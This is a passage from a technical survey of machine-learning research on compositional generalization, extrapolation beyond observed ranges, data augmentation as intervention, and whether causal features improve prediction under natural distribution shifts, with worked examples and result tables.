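Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on pictures of two balls that move up and down. The training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder could still generate that arrangement, while an ordinary one could not. On pictures from the missing region, the additive model's codes scored 89.5 out of 100 for matching the balls' heights, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary model's. In a second test, where the balls also moved sideways, they left out every picture in which one ball hid the other.

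Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theorem to some interactions between objects. Suppose a and b run from 0 to 1, the data contain no cases in which both exceed 0.5, and

$$x=f(a)+g(b)+c\,ab$$

We can apply the sum rule to a small square inside the data, with corners at 0 and 0.5, where its error will be 0.25c. If the error is 2, then c = 8, and we add 8 to the sum rule's answer for a = b = 1. This works because we assume the same formula holds everywhere. That assumption could fail without the data showing it, for example if a shadow appears only when both factors exceed 0.5. The theorem covers polynomial interactions up to the second degree, but the experiments test only whether the model separates objects.

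*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition for models with several layers of hidden causes. A new combination is safe if the parents of each hidden variable stay within a range that some training combination covers. MoCoDA applied much the same rule to the robot and its boxes.

### New combinations in realistic pictures

Brady and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas on photorealistic computer-generated pictures, each showing two animals against a background. The 32,000 test pictures showed animals against backgrounds they had never appeared with in the 11,520 training pictures. An answer counted as correct only if it named both animals and the background.

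The generative method first trains an autoencoder with one block of codes per animal or background. It then shuffles the blocks between pictures, generates new pictures from the resulting combinations, and trains the encoder to recover the codes from the new pictures.

| Method | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained directly on the pictures | 100.0% | 0.008% |
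| Autoencoder without generated pictures | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Generated pictures, flexible decoder | 99.8% | 78.5% |
| Generated pictures, decoder with limited interactions | 99.9% | 83.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the generated combinations, and limiting the interactions adds about five points. Brady and colleagues argue that such limits are easier to impose on a decoder than on an encoder, because a decoder's limits take the same form for every combination, while an encoder's depend on the shape of the whole set of pictures, including unseen ones.

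Generation isn't always necessary. Directly trained classifiers already scored 96–98% on new pairs of animals that never overlapped. Pretraining the encoder on large picture collections also helped a lot with new backgrounds. Shuffling wasn't possible for new pairings of animal and texture, because one block describes both. Brady and colleagues did not compare their method with cutting and pasting, and they used no real photographs, because nobody knows all the factors behind them.

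*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators handled unseen combinations when trained to predict continuous values, but not when trained to choose from a fixed list of image codes. This fits the theorems above, which all require smooth decoders.

### Predicting beyond the observed range

None of these theorems covers a value outside the range of a single factor. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, show how an assumption about an intermediate variable can extend the range. A is a setting that someone controls, Z is a hidden state, X is what we measure of that state and Y is the outcome:

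$$Z := MA+V,\qquad X := g(Z),\qquad Y := \ell(Z)+U$$

A has a linear effect on Z, but Z can have a nonlinear effect on Y. A is independent of the noise terms V and U, which may share a hidden cause.

Suppose Z = A + V and Y = Z² + U, where V follows N(0,1) and U has mean 0. The data cover settings of A from −1 to 1, and we want the average of Y under do(A = 3). If Z is recorded, the calculation has three steps.

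1. Regress Z on A. This gives the slope, 1, and the value of V for each record.
2. Learn how Y depends on Z, with V as an extra predictor so that Z doesn't get credit for a cause shared by V and U. Values of Z near 3 already occur, for example when A = 1 and V = 2.
3. Add 3 to each recorded V to get the values that Z would have at A = 3, and average the corresponding predictions of Y. The answer is 3² + 1 = 10.

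Only the straight line from A to Z has to continue beyond the data. If the effect of A levels off at 1, the true average is 1² + 1 = 2, but the method still gives 10.

The noise must also vary enough for the recorded values of Z to cover the range Z would take at the new value of A. If V always lies between −1 and 1, the recorded values of Z never exceed 2, but at A = 3 they would lie between 2 and 4. The data would then contain no information about the curve in that range. Normal noise has no such limit, but even at A = 1 only about 2% of records have Z above 3, so the estimate of the curve there depends on few records.

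If Z is hidden, Saengkyongam and colleagues train an encoder on X and require its codes to be, on average, a linear function of A. They prove that this recovers Z up to a shift and a linear mixing of its components, which is enough for the prediction. The proof requires X to determine Z exactly and A to have at least as many dimensions as Z.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that met the linear assumption. They trained it on 10,000 records with each component of A between −1 and 1, and tested it with each component between −3 and −1. With 2, 4 and 10 dimensions, its errors were close to those of a version given the true Z, and far smaller than those of a network that predicted Y from A alone. That network was a weak baseline because it was not given X.

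### When an altered copy can keep its label

Data augmentation usually means making altered copies of training examples, such as a rotated photograph of a cat, and keeping their labels. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an intervention on the input. If the alteration has no effect on the outcome, the altered records have the same distribution as if someone had changed the input while collecting the data.

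Let S, C and N be independent and follow N(0,1), and let

$$T := C+N,\qquad Y := S+C$$

The data set records S, T and Y, but not C. T has no effect on Y, yet ordinary regression predicts Y as S + 0.5T, because T contains information about C. Adding random noise to T in every record, without changing Y, changes the fitted weight on T. The table shows this weight and how accurately each fitted model predicts Y, both on unaltered records and on cases where someone sets T independently of C, with the same variance as in the original data.

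| Variance of the added noise | Weight on T | Squared error, T as recorded | Squared error, T set independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| T removed | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The noise moves the predictor towards the true effect, but makes its predictions worse wherever the old correlation still holds. Removing T moves the predictor all the way, so augmentation is more useful for images, where T is not a column that can be deleted.

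Akbar and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, augmentation never takes the estimate further from the true effect than ordinary training does, provided the changes it makes would not affect the outcome. Augmentation brings the estimate closer only if it alters a spurious feature. For example, adding noise to a feature unrelated to C would leave the weight on T at 0.5. Adding noise to S would break the condition, because Y depends on S. If that noise had variance 1, the weight on S would fall from its correct value of 1 to 0.5.

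They also propose recording each random alteration and penalising predictions that vary with it. A number α sets how much the ordinary loss counts relative to this penalty. In the example, with added noise of variance 2 and α = 0.1, the penalty lowers the weight on T from 0.25 to 0.04, the same weight that noise of variance 22 would give without the penalty.

Akbar and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed in the experiments, so the gains don't come from more data. One test used a real optical device in which a hidden variable controlled two lights, one shining on a camera and the other on a light sensor. The task was to estimate how the picture on a screen affected the sensor. Adding noise to the camera's pictures improved the estimate, and the penalty improved it further. However, noise in every pixel also changes the brightness that the sensor responds to, so the theorem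 doesn't strictly cover this test.

The other test used coloured digits, and the link between colour and label reversed after training. Small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position improved accuracy substantially, and the penalised version did best. Choosing those changes required knowing that they leave the correct label unchanged.

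## Whether relying on causes alone helps when real data shift

In the coloured-digit test, colour became misleading because the researchers reversed its link with the label. Real data may not shift so drastically, so it is an open question whether a predictor that ignores non-causal correlations does better at a new hospital or in another state.

### The argument for using only causes

If mechanisms change one at a time, a predictor that has learned how an outcome Y depends on its direct causes will still be correct when a new setting changes only the features, while other associations with Y may change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) state formally that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error across all possible interventions on the features. This result requires a record of every direct cause of Y. It also covers only the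 worst case, so another predictor may do better in any particular setting.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a common toy model, in which A causes Y and Y causes B:

$$A := N(0,E^2),\qquad Y := A + N(0,E^2),\qquad B := Y + N(0,1)$$

E differs between environments. The best prediction of Y from A alone is A in every environment. When both features are used, the best weights are 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B if E = 1, but 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B if E = 2.

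The causal predictor isn't necessarily more accurate, even though its weight is stable. If we train both predictors at E = 1 and test them at E = 2, the squared error is 1.25 for the one that uses A and B and 4 for the one that uses only A. B still tracks Y, so including it helps even though the weights are outdated. If E stays at 1 but B changes to −Y + N(0,1), the error is 3.5 with B and 1 without it.

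### How far a correlation must fall

Suppose a non-causal feature agrees with a yes-or-no label 90% of the time in training, and a causal feature agrees 75% of the time, both in training and elsewhere. A predictor that uses only one feature at a time will use the non-causal one. If that feature's agreement at deployment is q, keeping it gives an accuracy of q and dropping it gives 75%, so dropping it improves accuracy only if q is below 75%.

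| Agreement of the non-causal feature at deployment | Accuracy if kept | Accuracy if dropped | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | +65 points |

Using both features would not change the threshold if they are independent given the label. When they disagree, the non-causal feature's odds of 9 to 1 outweigh the causal feature's odds of 3 to 1, so the predictor would give the same answer as the non-causal feature alone.

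If the agreement will either stay at 90% or fall to 10%, dropping the feature raises expected accuracy only when the chance of a fall is above about 19%. Someone who cares only about the worst case should drop it even if a fall is less likely than that.

### Sixteen tasks with natural shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested the premise on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained predictors on some groups or places and tested them on others. For example, they trained diabetes predictors on white survey respondents and tested them on respondents of other races.

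The researchers classified the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The "arguably causal" set also includes features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome.

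| Diabetes features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, sex, marital status, past smoking |
| Arguably causal, including the 4 above | 17 | Income, body mass index, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke |
| All | 25 | The above, plus state and year |

The main comparison used 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new settings. Models that used the arguably causal set also beat those that used the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

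Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy in new settings fell significantly less when models used all features than when they used only causal ones. Hospital mortality was the only task where accuracy fell less with causal features, and the models using them simply predicted the most common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that had them. High blood pressure, for example, can be a useful sign of diabetes in every racial group.

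Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same feature sets on eight of the tasks and report average accuracies.

| Features | XGBoost, familiar settings | XGBoost, new settings | Neural network, familiar settings | Neural network, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
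| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

In new settings, XGBoost scores 7 points lower with the strict causal set than with all features, but only 0.3 points lower with the arguably causal set. The neural network does slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features. These averages come from randomly chosen model settings without tuning, so differences of half a point mean little. The results are strong evidence against keeping only a handful of certain causes, but they give little reason to avoid dropping a few features that are clearly not causes.

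Automatic methods did no better in Nastl and Hardt's tests. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and four other causal training methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm found causes of the outcome in only four of the 14 tasks they ran it on. For diabetes, the only cause it identified was high blood pressure, which they classify as an effect.

They also removed or added single features and, for 14 tasks, tested 500 random subsets of features. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the result, but its distribution differs greatly between schools.

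### Misclassified features and missing causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many features in the causal sets do not have a stable relation to the outcome. They looked at three tasks in which the causal sets did especially badly and found that many features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between settings. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or lacked data on hidden common causes.

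This explains the result, but Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on each task, and if they still couldn't identify stable causes, other users may not be able to either.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal predictor wins:

$$y = ax + s\,b^{T}r + N(0,1)$$

In the simulation, x is labelled causal and the features in r non-causal. Both predictors were trained with s = 1. The one using all features did better when s stayed at 1 in the test, and the one using only x did better when s became −1. If x and r are independent and r averages zero, the excess error is proportional to (1 − s)² with r and to s² without it, so dropping r reduces the error once s falls below 0.5. However, r appears in the equation for y, which would normally make it a cause. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of dropping unstable features, whether or not they are causal.

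Reddy and colleagues focus on missing causes. Suppose Y := X + U, where X is recorded, U is not, and the two are independent. The data also contain Z, which equals U plus noise with variance 0.25 and has no effect on Y. In training, U follows N(0,1), so the best predictor of Y is X + 0.8Z. In the new setting, U follows N(3,1). The predictor that uses only X, a true cause, has a mean squared error of 10, while the one that also uses Z has an error of 0.56 because Z carries information about the missing cause.

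Adding such stand-ins for a hidden cause also reduced the error in their own simulations. They argue that hidden causes are also common in real tabular data, because the features, the outcome and the relations between them all shift between settings. But changes in the mechanisms themselves could also produce these shifts, so the evidence for hidden causes is indirect.

### A graph inferred across environments

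*Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability* (Ge, Arık and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result. Its method, ISL, divides the training data into environments, either by source or by clustering. It fits a NOTEARS-style graph in each environment but requires every graph to use the same inputs to predict Y. ISL treats the inputs that remain as the causes of Y and fits the final predictor to those alone.

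In the simulated data, some variables are effects of Y, and the strength of their link to Y varies between environments. Ge and colleagues drew that strength at random for the shifted test data. The table shows squared errors on those data.

| Variables in the graph | Ordinary network | CASTLE | ISL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
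| 9 | 0.031 | 0.160 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.007 |

ISL does at least as well as the ordinary network every time, and much better with nine variables. On data without the shift, the two are about equal. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper gives the ordinary network an error of 0.094 with 20 variables, not 0.018. ISL may also need to be given the true environments. With 20 variables, its error rose from 0.007 to 0.061 when the clustering program estimated them instead.

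The tests on non-simulated benchmarks did not include a shift. Ge and colleagues randomly split the Boston housing data, and ISL's squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for CASTLE and 0.16 for the ordinary network. With a single environment, ISL's error was 0.067, so about 85% of its gain over the ordinary network doesn't depend on comparing environments and probably comes from reduced overfitting. The researchers also randomly split car-insurance data based on a known causal network. ISL's error was lower than the ordinary network's for three of four outcomes and equal for the fourth.

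### Why engineered and natural tests disagree

Researchers who engineer a shift usually choose one well below the break-even point. In the coloured-digit test of *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), a predictor can reach at most 75% accuracy, and the link between colour and digit differs greatly between the training and test data. NuRD's coloured-digit test and the X-ray experiments with an engineered link between sex and effusion also weakened or reversed the training correlation.

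Natural shifts are often milder. *Spawrious* (2023) cites a satellite-image benchmark whose test pictures were taken several years after the training pictures. The pictures change, but the correlations in the training data don't reverse. If the non-causal feature's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%, a predictor that uses the feature loses 10 points of accuracy but is still 5 points ahead of one that never used it.

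Methods that do well on engineered tests can therefore fail on natural ones, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes this about earlier benchmarks. On PACS, where the shift is in artistic style, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. The paper's own method, which looks for relations shared by only some of the training styles, reaches 86.0%, so requiring a relation to hold in every style may discard useful features. But a competing mixture-of-experts method scores 87.3%, so the result doesn't establish that invariance is the best approach.

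Ordinary training often wins on popular benchmarks, and models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the shifted data too. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute both patterns to test sets in which the harmful correlations don't shift. Such benchmarks can't show whether a method protects against a reversal of those correlations, but they may still represent the shifts that many users will face.

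Averages can also hide groups in which the usual pattern reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched widely used test sets and found groups of similar examples in which higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. In the break-even example, suppose agreement is 90% for nine tenths of the new cases and 10% for the rest. The average is 82%, so keeping the feature looks right, but it gives the wrong answer for nine in ten people in the smaller group. Because the paper's search targeted such failures, it doesn't show how common they are.

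Nastl and Hardt's simulations also suggest that reversals matter more than ordinary shifts. Using all features was best except when a strong shift affected only the effects of the outcome.

In one medical case, using a correlation to choose treatment could reverse it. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records could rate them as low-risk and recommend treatment at home, without the care that had lowered their death rate.
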